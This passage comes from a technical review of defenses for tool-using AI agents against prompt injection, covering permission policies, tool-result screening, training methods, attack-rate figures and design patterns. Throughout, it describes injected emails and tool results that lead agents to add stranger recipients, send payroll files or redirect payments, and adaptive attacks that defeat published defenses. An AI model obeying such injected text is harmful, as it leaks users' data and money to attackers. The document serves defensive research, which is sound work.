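An agent's permissions can also depend on its task. *PRISM* learns roles from records of past tasks, giving each role the permissions its tasks need and as few others as possible. A second component reads a new task's description and assigns a role before the agent starts. The roles cut granted permissions by 78.3%, and agents completed 78.2% of tasks. The "blast radius", a measure of how much a hijacked agent could reach, fell from 100% to 15.9%. The system classified permissions as necessary or unnecessary with 88.7% accuracy, so it still withheld some useful permissions or granted some needless ones.

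Leaving the choice of tools to the agent would be worse. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 models in 544 scenarios, in which six models chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

Users also change their requests partway through. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that records which part of the request each permission depends on. If the user decided not to send the schedule, the office assistant would lose access to the files but could still fetch the forecast. The system improved safety and task success for three models on two tasks.

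A grant for the office assistant's original request would let it read the client's mail, search files, fetch the forecast and send a reply. It would block an injected instruction to delete files or change the calendar. It would also block a legitimate step that nobody foresaw, such as looking up the site's address in the calendar. The grant would still have to include the send-mail tool, which an attacker would want for stealing data.

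*Bounded Agents* (2026) reports this problem on AgentDojo. The test inserted the attacker's tool calls directly, as if the model had already followed the injected instructions, across 609 pairings of a user's task with an attack. Eighteen attacks succeeded despite the restrictions. In 14 of them, the attack used the same type of action as the user's task, so a rule based on action type couldn't distinguish the two.

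### Why an allowed tool is still dangerous

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with one of AgentDojo's banking tasks. A user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The correct call changes scheduled payment 7 to the new amount. The notice also contains an injected instruction to change scheduled payment 6 so that the money goes to the attacker. Both calls use the same tool, so an allowlist of tool names must either permit or refuse both.

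Developers often have only an allowlist of tools unless they build finer controls themselves. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, read the public code of LangChain, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three let a developer choose which tools to expose, but by default none checks whether the argument values in a call are authorized before running it. They may check that an account number has the right format, but an attacker's account number would pass that check.

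### A policy for the send-mail tool

An argument-level policy for the office assistant could be as short as this:

| Part of the call | Rule |
|---|---|
| Tool | This policy covers send_mail only |
| To, cc and bcc | Every address must be on this client's record in the customer database |
| Attachments | Every file must be in the project's "Shared with client" folder |
| Number of messages | One per task |
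| Anything else | Refuse |

Suppose the customer database lists one address for the client, maria@client.example. The assistant finds the schedule in the shared folder and proposes to send it to Maria with the forecast in the body. The application checks the call against each row. The tool is send_mail, the only recipient is the client's listed address, the file is in the right folder and the assistant hasn't yet sent a message, so the application runs the call.

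Suppose hostile text in Maria's message leads the assistant to add a stranger in the bcc field. The tool, attachment and main recipient still pass their checks, but the stranger's address isn't in the database. The application refuses the whole call before the mail tool runs and tells the assistant why. The assistant can then propose the message again without the stranger, and Maria still gets her schedule.

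With the last row of the policy, known as default deny, the policy writer doesn't have to foresee every bad call. The policy still has to check every field that matters. If it had checked only the "to" field, it would have let the second message through.

This policy does not restrict the message body, so the assistant could still paste private text into a reply to Maria. If an attacker controlled Maria's account, every check would pass. The policy also blocks some legitimate requests. If Maria asks the assistant to copy in a new site manager, the message fails until someone adds the manager to the database.

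Mellafe Zuvic built a similar check, ScopeGate, which also limits payment amounts and refuses a call if the check itself fails with an error. It blocked all 48 prepared test calls, which were disguised or malformed versions of forbidden calls. It also blocked all 29 unauthorized calls that an attacker model attempted over 40 rounds, even though the model received the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls, but ten is too few to estimate a false positive rate. An earlier prototype had let an invalid payment amount through, so even a deterministic check can contain programming errors.

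### ToolFence: rules about where a value came from

A fixed list of recipients works poorly when the right value becomes known only during the task. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, address this with rules about a value's source. They call the attack they want to stop "within-tool hijacking", because the attacker keeps the intended tool and changes an argument. For the office assistant, their system would work roughly like this:

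1. A model reads the user's request and a reviewed list of tool definitions. It sees no emails, tool results or descriptions written by strangers.
2. From these it writes a permission to send one message. The recipient must come from the sender field of the client's email, and the attachment must come from the file search. The wording of the message is free.
3. When the agent proposes a message, an ordinary program compares its arguments with the values those tools actually returned. An address from the weather server's reply fails the check.
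4. If the call passes, the program uses up the permission, so a second message fails even if it is identical.
5. If the agent needs a tool that the first step left out, a separate model reviews the request and may grant a new, narrow permission. The agent must then propose the call again, and the program checks it.

Exact values in the user's request can also set the rule. If the user asks for a payment of $100 to a named account, the agent may make one $100 payment to that account.

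Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks, using attacks not designed to defeat it. The following results are for Qwen3-max, one of the four models they tested.

| Benchmark | Kind of attack | Attack success without → with ToolFence | Benign utility without → with ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Hostile text in tool results | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| MCPTox | Tool poisoning | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% |
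| ASB | Hostile text in results or in the agent's memory | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% |
| AgentLAB | Attacks spread over many steps | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% |

On a sample of 200 AgentDojo cases, the average time per task rose from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds (1.63 times as long). The number of tasks completed also fell only slightly.

The argument rules provided much of the protection. When Li and colleagues removed them and kept the rest of the system, attack success on ASB with Llama 3.3 70B rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the later grants in step 5 barely changed attack success but reduced the share of attacked tasks the agent completed from 44.3% to 35.8%.

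In another of their tests, permissions that named only the tool let through about 89% of 285 unauthorized calls, while the full rules let through 1.75%. The researchers had added calls that repeated an earlier action or came at the wrong stage of a task, which a tool-only permission cannot catch, so the rise from 5.1% to 24.0% is a better guide to what argument rules add against ordinary attacks.

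All five unauthorized calls that passed the full rules came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account as that of a "new landlord". A rule that accepts values from the user can't block the attacker's account when a deceived user supplies it. The AgentLAB attacks instead spread their instructions over several records until the harmful step looked like a necessary part of the job, and the reviewing model sometimes granted permissions that were too broad.

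### Progent and SARA

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) expresses permissions as logical rules. Each rule allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions, such as the recipient being on a list. Rules that forbid a call take priority, and a call that matches no rule is blocked. A model drafts the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

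These changes are risky because the model now reads tool results, which an attacker may have written. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy P allows, a proposed policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the new policy allows nothing that the old one refused. A solver, a program that decides such logical questions, makes this check without a language model. If the office assistant may write to anyone at the client's company, a change that limits it to Maria takes effect at once. A change that adds an outside address needs approval.

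*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* describes SARA, a system that separates what led the agent to take an action from what authorizes it. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent can learn the report's file number only from a search result, so a rule against using anything from tool results would make the task impossible. The same search result might also contain an instruction to send a copy to an outsider. The agent needs the file number to do what the user authorized, but sending the copy would go beyond that authorization.

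SARA first turns the user's request into a record of permitted actions and their limits. A model then examines each tool result separately and notes any action it suggests, along with the proposed arguments, without judging whether the suggestion is malicious. Once such a suggestion has appeared, every later call with outside effects must pass three checks:

- The call must fit the user's goal.
- It must follow from earlier steps that SARA allowed and that succeeded.
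- Each argument must have support from the user's request, from those earlier steps or from a harmless default.

If the outsider's address first appeared in a suggested action, it is acceptable only if the user independently authorized it. Finding it again in a later search result isn't enough.

Progent's check on a finished policy is exact, but the policy may be wrong. SARA can judge a new situation without a rule for it, but it relies on models, which can err on any call, so *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* offers no formal guarantee.

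| System | Agent's model | Attack success on AgentDojo | Benign utility | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little changed | A model call to draft the policy, then one or two after each tool call |
| SARA | GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% → 0.06% | 72.5% → 66.7% | 1.91 times the input tokens |
| SARA | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 33.3% → 0.6% | 87.7% → 81.2% | Not measured |

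The rates aren't directly comparable, because the models and attacks differed. Shi and colleagues also left out two AgentDojo attacks meant to sway the agent's choice of hotel. On ASB, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Many of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

Shi and colleagues measured Progent's 1.0% attack success rate by assuming a careless user who approved every policy expansion. The solver's warnings therefore had no effect, and the result does not test the solver. The first policy alone, with no updates, had already reduced attack success to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from the policy a model wrote from the user's request before it saw any hostile text. Three adaptive attacks, including attempts to make the model loosen the policy, raised attack success only slightly.

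SARA's evaluation was larger, with 3,528 attack cases on AgentDojo and 5,202 on AgentDyn, but it shows less about an adaptive attacker because its four attack wordings all came from earlier work. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, SARA cut attack success from 16.1% to 0.2%, while benign utility fell from 65.0% to 56.0% and input tokens rose to 2.21 times the original. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* also tested SARA without its final veto on unsupported arguments, which stops some attacks but also refuses some legitimate calls. Without the veto, attack success rose to 2.5% on AgentDojo and 2.7% on AgentDyn, and benign utility improved by about three points on each.

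Most of these tests used models that were small or already old by late 2026. Newer models often resist injection better, so a policy has fewer attacks left to stop. With Claude Sonnet 4, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. But companies often run agents on cheaper models. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which low-cost models attempted the unauthorized action 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for flagship models.

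### Measuring what a defense leaves open

A low attack success rate can hide a loose policy. If the model ignores a hostile instruction, the defense never has to decide on the attacker's call, and the test counts a success either way. Sharma and colleagues therefore put calls to the defense directly, including many that the agent never proposed. Their score, over-privilege leakage, is

leakage = (total weight of needless calls allowed) / (total weight of needless calls offered)

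The weight depends on the possible harm. A reversible read that affects only the user has a weight of 1, and an irreversible action that affects a third party or moves money has a weight of 27. Suppose a test of the office assistant's policy includes three needless file reads and one message to a stranger. A policy that allows only the reads scores 3/30, or 10%, while one that allows only the message scores 27/30, or 90%. A second score measures the share of necessary calls that get through, so a defense can't do well by refusing everything.

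Sharma and colleagues applied this to five defenses on AgentDojo, including Progent. Two of them had leakage within 0.009 of each other, but the one that leaked slightly less completed more of the ordinary tasks, by 37 percentage points. A defense that completes fewer tasks is therefore not necessarily more secure.

### Limiting the combination of capabilities

The rules so far judge one call at a time, while Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits what a session may combine. Under this rule, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change state or communicate externally. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property also covers changes such as deleting files.

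The office assistant's request needs all three, so its employer must give one up.

| Property given up | What the assistant can still do | Request that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Handle mail from trusted senders, search files and reply | Answer a new customer or fetch the stranger's forecast |
| Private data | Look up public information and write to people | Find the schedule or read the client's earlier mail |
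| Outside effects | Read everything and draft a reply | Send the reply without a person's approval |

Meta also accepts a version of the last option in which the agent may write only to trusted recipients. The send-mail policy above does this, but the weather tool would still contact a stranger's server. The employer could remove that tool or restrict its location argument to a short list of towns.

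An agent can sometimes change which properties it has during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first uses the internet, then loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This wouldn't help the office assistant, which has to send its message after reading both the client's email and the private files. For tasks that need all three properties at once, the rule requires supervision, such as a person's approval.

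Meta hasn't reported how many tasks the rule prevents agents from completing. It acknowledges that the rule is a poor fit for some popular uses, such as background jobs where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective. The Frontier Model Forum suggests the same restriction for higher-risk uses, which is easier to justify than applying it everywhere. Even when an agent follows the rule, an injection can still make it give its user false information.

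### Who writes the policy

The most detailed rules give the best results in these tests, but someone has to write them. Mellafe Zuvic argues that a model should not write any part of a policy, even in advance. A model that both proposes calls and decides which are permitted can make the same mistake in both roles, so a single injection could corrupt both. People should supply the lists of accounts and recipients, and the model should be unable to change them.

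This is practical for values a company already records, such as its clients' addresses or its suppliers' bank accounts. It is much harder for the details of each task. Shi and colleagues consider it impractical to write a policy by hand for every request and every step. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that manual policies are error-prone and that Progent's guarantees depend on the policies being correct and complete. Users who write their own rules may also make them too broad for convenience.

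Having a model draft the policy saves that work. If the model sees only the user's request and trusted tool definitions, as in the first step of both Progent and ToolFence, an email can't influence the draft. This answers much of Mellafe Zuvic's objection, though the model can still misunderstand the request. "Send the client whatever they need," for example, could authorize almost anything. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that it can be unclear which permissions a request implies, and that a manipulated request may ask for more than the user intended.

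The objection is stronger for later updates, because by then the model has read untrusted results. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that a hostile result could lead Progent to relax its own policy. The solver flags any such change, but someone must then decide correctly whether to allow it. In Shi and colleagues' tests, 6% of updates needed approval, and attack success fell to 0% when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. The 0% result depends on a security-conscious reviewer who would reject an unfamiliar recipient.

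A company can combine the two approaches. Progent lets it write fixed rules that apply before the model's policy and can't be overridden by later updates. The office assistant's employer could write the rule on mail recipients by hand, since a mistake in that rule would do serious harm, and let a model decide which folders each task needs. An error by the model could then expose the wrong file to the assistant, but it couldn't add a stranger to the list of recipients.

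Even a perfect policy covers only tool calls. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as a listing that gets an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options. They also exclude attacks on the agent's written answer. For example, hostile text in the client's email could make the office assistant tell its user the wrong date for the site visit without making a forbidden call.

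## Screening tool results and training models to resist them

The client's email could give the assistant a wrong date because the email's text had already reached the model. Controls on tool results act earlier, between the mail tool and the model's context. An application can classify each result as hostile or harmless, mark it as untrusted data, or rewrite it to keep only the needed facts. The model's developer can also train it to disregard instructions in tool results, which helps every application that uses the model.

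### Classifying each result

A classifier reads a tool result and scores how likely it is to contain an injection. If the score exceeds a threshold, the application withholds the result, stops the task or warns the agent. The classifier is usually a small model trained on examples of attacks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, screens its tool results with a probe of this kind.

In *SPILLWAY*, Lim, Chang and Lee (2026) ran one such detector on AgentDojo with three small models. Averaged over the models and the benchmark's four kinds of work, the detector cut attack success from 30.5% to 6.0% but also cut benign utility from 54.0% to 33.2%. False alarms on ordinary text probably caused most of the lost tasks.

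False alarms disrupt long tasks most, because the agent reads more results that could be wrongly flagged. Raising the detection threshold would prevent some of these disruptions but let more attacks through. Warning the model about a flagged result disrupts the task less than blocking the result, but the model still reads any hostile text in it.

### Marking text as data

An application can mark a tool result, leaving its text in place but telling the model how to treat it. Two techniques do this without an extra model call. In spotlighting, the application puts delimiters around each tool result and tells the model to ignore any command between them. The other technique repeats the user's request after the tool result, so that the user's instruction comes last in the context.

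Spotlighting had little effect on the agents that Lim and colleagues tested. Attack success fell only from 30.5% to 28.3%, and benign utility from 54.0% to 52.8%. The earlier finding by Ye and colleagues, that models respond more to how a text sounds than to its role tag, suggests a reason. A delimiter is another tag, and a model without special training is unlikely to treat the text inside it differently.

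### Parsing one email

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a system that extracts the data an agent needs from a tool's result and discards the rest. Tools return more than the agent needs, and the extra data can hold an injection. For example, an agent that wants a contact's email address may also receive a phone number, a description and a comments field, any of which could contain one.

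Suppose Maria's email to the office assistant contains a greeting, a request for the project schedule, the date of the site visit and a signature. Below these is a forwarded thread in which someone has hidden an instruction to send the payroll file to a stranger. The system would handle the email like this:

1. When the assistant decides to call the mail tool, the system asks the model what data it expects back, what format the data should have and what values would make sense.
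2. The mail tool runs and returns the whole email, which the system holds back from the assistant.
3. The system gives the email and the expected formats to a model and asks for the smallest set of data that fits.
4. The assistant receives only that set.

| Data the assistant expects | Required form | Value that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's address | An email address | maria@client.example |
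| Document the client wants | The name of one document | Project schedule |
| Date of the site visit | A date | 2026-12-10 |

The payroll instruction fits none of the three rows, so the parsing model drops it along with the greeting and the signature. But that model still has to read the hostile text and could be fooled by it. Yu and colleagues also leave the format checks to this model, although an ordinary program could check a date or an address more reliably.

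Parsing is less useful when the assistant needs the full text, for example to summarize the email. The system therefore has a second module, which shows the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the system treats the text as suspicious and asks the model to remove whatever prompted the call. This would catch the payroll instruction, but it might also remove Maria's request for the schedule, which could prompt a tool call too.

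### What parsing costs

Yu and colleagues tested their system and several simpler defenses on AgentDojo. Each cell below gives benign utility, then attack success under the strongest of their three attacks.

| Treatment of tool results | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3-32b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% / 26.5% | 49.5% / 22.2% | 83.5% / 29.8% |
| Classifier | 39.2% / 4.1% | 34.0% / 5.3% | 37.1% / 6.3% |
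| Delimiters | 70.1% / 23.3% | 50.5% / 13.2% | 80.4% / 25.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 69.1% / 14.8% | 54.6% / 11.8% | 77.3% / 16.9% |
| Parsing, then the tool-call check | 48.5% / 0.5% | 28.9% / 0.0% | 45.4% / 0.1% |

The full method stopped nearly every attack but made the agents much less useful. On all three models, the undefended agents completed more of the attacked tasks than the defended ones. With Qwen3-32b, the undefended agent completed 66.0% of them and the defended agent 47.4%. Yu and colleagues nonetheless describe the method's utility under attack as competitive.

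Much of the loss came from the tool-call check. Models that reason at length were more likely to mistake ordinary data for a trigger and delete it. When Yu and colleagues dropped the check and gave the parser the whole conversation, Qwen3-32b completed 72.2% of ordinary tasks, and attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time on average, compared with 10.3% with no defense. This was a much better trade-off than the full method gave. The same change didn't work for Llama 3.1 70B, where the extra history caused parser errors and benign utility fell from 38.1% to 25.8%.

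The design also adds at least three model calls for each tool result, one to state what the agent expects, one to parse and one to check, plus a fourth if the system has to remove something. An agent that reads ten results would make at least thirty extra calls.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that parsing can't catch a false value in the right format. For example, the forwarded thread could list a stranger's address as Maria's new one.

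### SPILLWAY: fixed rules and a check on destinations

Lim and colleagues address that gap by combining a rewriting step with a check on where each action goes. Both use fixed rules and use a model for only a small part of the work. The check relies on tools returning some data in typed fields. For example, an email's sender arrives in a field that can hold only an address, while most injections arrive in free text such as the body.

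The rewriting step searches for forged chat turns, passages in the benchmark's usual injection format, sentences that address the agent about its task, and claims that a payee's account has changed. It replaces each match with a placeholder and keeps a copy as evidence. When a sentence addresses the agent, the step removes everything from that sentence to the end of the tool result. Maria's request would therefore remain if such an injection came at the bottom of her email, but the step would remove the whole message if it came at the top.

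When the assistant proposes an action, the program collects the destinations that came from tool output and not from the user's own words. Call this set N. It allows the action if

N ⊆ I and N ∩ F = ∅

where I is the set of identities that read-only tools returned in typed fields, and F is the set of those that appear in free text. A reply to maria@client.example passes, because that address came from the sender field. A message to the stranger fails, because the stranger's address appeared only in the body.

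The second condition can also block legitimate calls, because many people put their address in their signature, and a signature is free text. If Maria did so, the reply would have to satisfy one of several further rules, such as one for addresses that match a name the user wrote and a known domain. If no rule applies, a model acting as judge may restore the call. It decides separately whether the user's task implies this recipient and whether the user asked for this action and content. Both answers must be yes, and a missing answer counts as no. The program never consults the judge about a destination found in the removed text. This restriction proved necessary when, in a version without the rewriting step, the judge approved a payment to the attacker's account after the user had asked the agent to "pay the bill".

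No attack succeeded in 2,847 attacked cases on AgentDojo across three small models. If the cases were independent, the true success rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. On average, benign utility fell only from 54.0% to 52.2%, and the share of attacked tasks completed rose from 41.7% to 47.4% because the distracting text never reached many of the agents. But on Slack tasks, benign utility fell for all three models, in one case from 61.9% to 47.6%.

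The judge added little delay in the two kinds of work that Lim and colleagues timed in detail. It ran an average of 0.43 times per task on Slack and 0.05 times on office work, and tasks took less than half a second longer. The judge had 31 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for the agent's model, and ran on the researchers' own hardware, so someone has to pay to host it.

The rewriting rules name the format used in the main test, so they probably look more useful than they would be against unfamiliar wording. The security result doesn't depend on the rules, because the destination check alone also stopped every attack in a test on one model. Three newer kinds of attack didn't do much better. Two never succeeded in the main replays, although the researchers had used four of the 389 cases in one set to help write their rules. On fresh banking cases from the same source, attack success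 was 1.4% in one set and zero in another. The third attack, trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded 56.8% of the time against an undefended agent and 0.6% against SPILLWAY.

SPILLWAY's formal guarantee assumes that the attacker writes only free text, but anyone who emails the office assistant also supplies the sender field. Lim and colleagues tried a version in which the attacker was the sender. SPILLWAY blocked the one attack that had worked on the undefended agent, but one attack is too few to show whether the defense is reliable in this case. Someone must also declare which arguments of each new tool are destinations. SPILLWAY checks where information goes, not whether it is true, so the assistant could still tell its user the wrong date.

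### Training models to resist injected instructions

Training aims to make the model treat a command in an email as content rather than as an instruction to follow. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI taught a model to rank instructions by source, with the developer's above the user's and the user's above anything in a tool result. The training examples taught the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that served the user's goal and to answer as if conflicting ones were absent.

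Yu and colleagues describe StruQ, which marks data with a special separator and trains the model to treat what follows as data. This training makes the separator more effective than an ordinary delimiter.

SecAlign, a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2024, uses preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. For the office assistant, a training example could contain Maria's email with the payroll instruction. The preferred answer, y₊, deals with the schedule. The rejected answer, y₋, sends the payroll file. Training then minimizes

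L = −log σ(β [log r(y₊) − log r(y₋)])

where r(y) is the probability that the model now gives to an answer divided by the probability it gave before this training, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The model therefore learns both what to do and what to avoid, whereas ordinary fine-tuning shows it only good answers. Chen and colleagues reported success rates below 10% for a range of attacks, including some more sophisticated than those in the training data.

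In adversarial training, developers search for attacks that work on the current model and train the next version on those attacks. The search can be automated. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes GPT-Red, an attacker model that OpenAI trained through self-play.

Training doesn't make tasks run any slower, and it protects even developers who have taken no precautions of their own. OpenAI credits training with most of the protection in ChatGPT, where most known attacks fail because the model refuses. But a company that rents a model can't retrain it, and one that runs its own must repeat the training whenever it changes the base model. A model also shouldn't ignore every request it finds in a tool result. The office assistant's user asked it to find out what the client wants, so it has to act on one request in Maria's email while refusing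 another.

### Attack rates on recent models

The figures companies publish for their models come from different tests, and the number of attempts an attacker gets matters as much as the model. *Section 8* is an online summary of the system card (the developer's published report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and TechRepublic give results for models from later that year.

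| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Indirect injection, one attempt | About 0.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The same, 100 attempts | 4.8%, or 6.1% with extended thinking |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Control of a computer, one attempt | 0.43% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Browser use, without added safeguards | 1 of 148 environments |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser use | 0 of 129 scenarios |
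| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's indirect-injection benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | The same | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect-injection tests, average over attempts | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks written by GPT-Red | About 0.05% |

Results within one company's tests have improved quickly. Attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 80.4% of the browser environments, and against Mythos Preview in only one of the same environments. Readers can't use the table to rank Claude against GPT, because 3.77% is an average over attempts in OpenAI's environments and 2.0% is a rate after 15 attempts in another organization's. VentureBeat complained early in 2026 that laboratories publish different measures and leave some out, and the later figures have the same problem.

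Repeated attempts still raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt against Mythos Preview had an independent 0.1% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 9.5% of the time. The measured rate of 4.8% to 6.1% is lower, which suggests that an attack that fails once will tend to keep failing, but it is still around fifty times the rate for a single attempt. If an attacker can send an office assistant a hundred emails, its employer should plan on the 100-attempt rate.

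Opus 5's true attack success rate could be above zero, even though no attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent and typical of real attacks, a true rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. As TechRepublic points out about OpenAI's tests, such percentages are also not the probability of a breach in a deployed product, which has other controls and faces other attacks.

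Anthropic has since released newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test, without the extra safeguards that the company uses in production. In the same round of agent tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model compared. A gain in resistance to injection therefore doesn't imply a gain in refusal of harmful requests, or vice versa.

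Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, in simulated conversations, the model was more willing than Opus 5 to accept a claim of permission it could not check. The audit covered users who ask for harmful things, so it gives no injection rate. The finding may still be relevant to injection because hostile emails often claim authority too.

### The dispute over detection

OpenAI gives a 2025 example of a prompt injection email that looked like a routine follow-up about a restructuring. The email stated that the recipient's assistant had full authorization to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee.

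OpenAI argues that classifiers usually miss fully developed attacks like this one. The wording is normal for an office, so the classifier would have to know that no such compliance system exists. That is much like spotting a lie, often without the facts needed to check it. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to fool the worker, so it limits the size of refunds.

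A filter can be useful even if it misses some attacks. Suppose 2% of injection attempts succeed against a model, and a filter independently stops four-fifths of those. The success rate drops to 0.4%, and the expected number of attempts before a success rises from 50 to 250. Each failed attempt also gives the defender a chance to notice and block the sender.

That arithmetic is weakest in assuming that the model and the filter fail independently. The emails that fool the model are likely to be the plausible ones, which a filter also tends to pass. Test results don't settle whether this happens. In the experiments by Lim and colleagues, the detector cut the reinforcement-learning attacker's success rate from 56.8% to 2.5%, a large effect on attacks that went well beyond the standard template. But the researchers replayed attacks made in advance, so the attacker could not learn what this detector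 would pass.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. OpenAI objects to relying on input filtering alone, and its own main defense, a trained model, is also probabilistic. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a talk by security researcher Ariel Fogel, who likewise wants companies to move beyond prevention and limit what an agent can do after an injection succeeds. Whether a filter is worth adding then depends mostly on how often it raises false alarms. A filter that stops an agent from completing a third of its ordinary tasks, as the detectors above did, is too disruptive for most offices, while one that rarely interrupts anyone is useful even if a patient attacker can get past it.

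### What adaptive attacks did to published defenses

The strongest evidence against trusting any single defense is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025). The paper tested twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including prompting, filtering and training methods, using attacks adapted to each one. In the original tests, which used fixed attacks, the reported attack success rate was near zero for most of them. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

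Later results are less extreme but point the same way. Progent, the permission system from the previous section, did well against its own developers' adaptive attacks. AutoDojo, a 2026 project, then used an automatic optimizer to write injections against it. In the replays by Lim and colleagues, these injections raised attack success against Progent with GPT-4o-mini from 7.6% to 12.4% on Slack tasks and from 2.9% to 12.1% on travel tasks. Progent still blocked most of the attacks, which succeeded against the undefended agent in 57.1% and 32.9% of the same cases. A defense that restricts actions seems to lose less of its protection under adaptive attack than one that only judges text.

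Lim and colleagues also cite a defense in which a language model cleans each tool result. When its developers tested it with an adaptive attack, the attack success rate rose to 30% on Slack tasks. In another study they cite, attackers imitated the metadata that surrounds a message instead of giving instructions, and most of the defenses tested failed. The exception was a strict policy in CaMeL, a system in which a model writes the agent's plan as a program and an interpreter checks how data flows through it.

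The two systems in this section have not faced comparable tests. Yu and colleagues used three fixed attacks, all well known by 2024. SPILLWAY did well against newer attacks, but those were designed for other targets. Lim and colleagues say the judge and the rules for indirectly named recipients still need adaptive testing. Both systems' near-zero attack success rates are best read as results against attackers who don't know the defense is there.

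### What the theoretical arguments rule out

According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. In Poireault's report, Fogel attributes this to the lack of a boundary between instructions and data. Pant and colleagues formalize this problem in a theorem that applies to models whose representations of trusted and untrusted text overlap.

A simpler argument applies to any filter, however good the model behind it. Suppose a supplier's email gives a new bank account, and the same words could come from the supplier or from a thief who has taken over the account. A filter that sees only the email must treat both cases alike. If a fraction q of such emails are honest, the filter's error rate is at least

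min(q, 1 − q)

Suppose nine in ten emails are honest, the tenth is an attempted theft, and nothing in the text distinguishes them. A filter that passes every email is wrong 10% of the time, and each error is a theft. Blocking every email stops the thefts but loses the honest messages. More training data won't help the filter tell them apart. This example puts numbers on OpenAI's comparison between detecting prompt injection and detecting a lie.

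The argument holds only if honest and hostile senders sometimes write the same text and the filter has nothing else to go on. The first condition is met for messages about changed bank details or new contact addresses, which a careful attacker would imitate. It is not met for cruder attacks, since no honest client asks an assistant to forward the payroll file. A trained model or a classifier can therefore keep improving against cruder attacks for a long time, as the falling attack success rates for recent models suggest.

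A developer can change the second assumption. The office assistant's employer could compare a new bank account with its own supplier records, or have someone call the supplier on a number it already has. SPILLWAY's destination check also uses information from outside the message body (the user's request and the typed fields), so it works without determining whether the body is truthful. The formula doesn't rule out any of these checks, because they use evidence that the attacker didn't write.

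## Keeping untrusted data from steering the agent's plan

Some defenses, unlike filters on tool results, don't have to judge whether text is hostile. In these, the agent chooses its actions from the user's request alone, before it reads any email or web page. Ordinary software then tracks where each value came from and limits what the agent may do with it. Hostile text can still reach a model in such a system, but not the model that chooses the actions.

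### Six ways to separate planning from reading

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can reliably meet this standard, so all six of their patterns restrict what an agent can do.

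| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through tool results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any results | Change the content of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
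| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and uses tools; a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text | Change a value that the quarantined model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The application deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the deletion |

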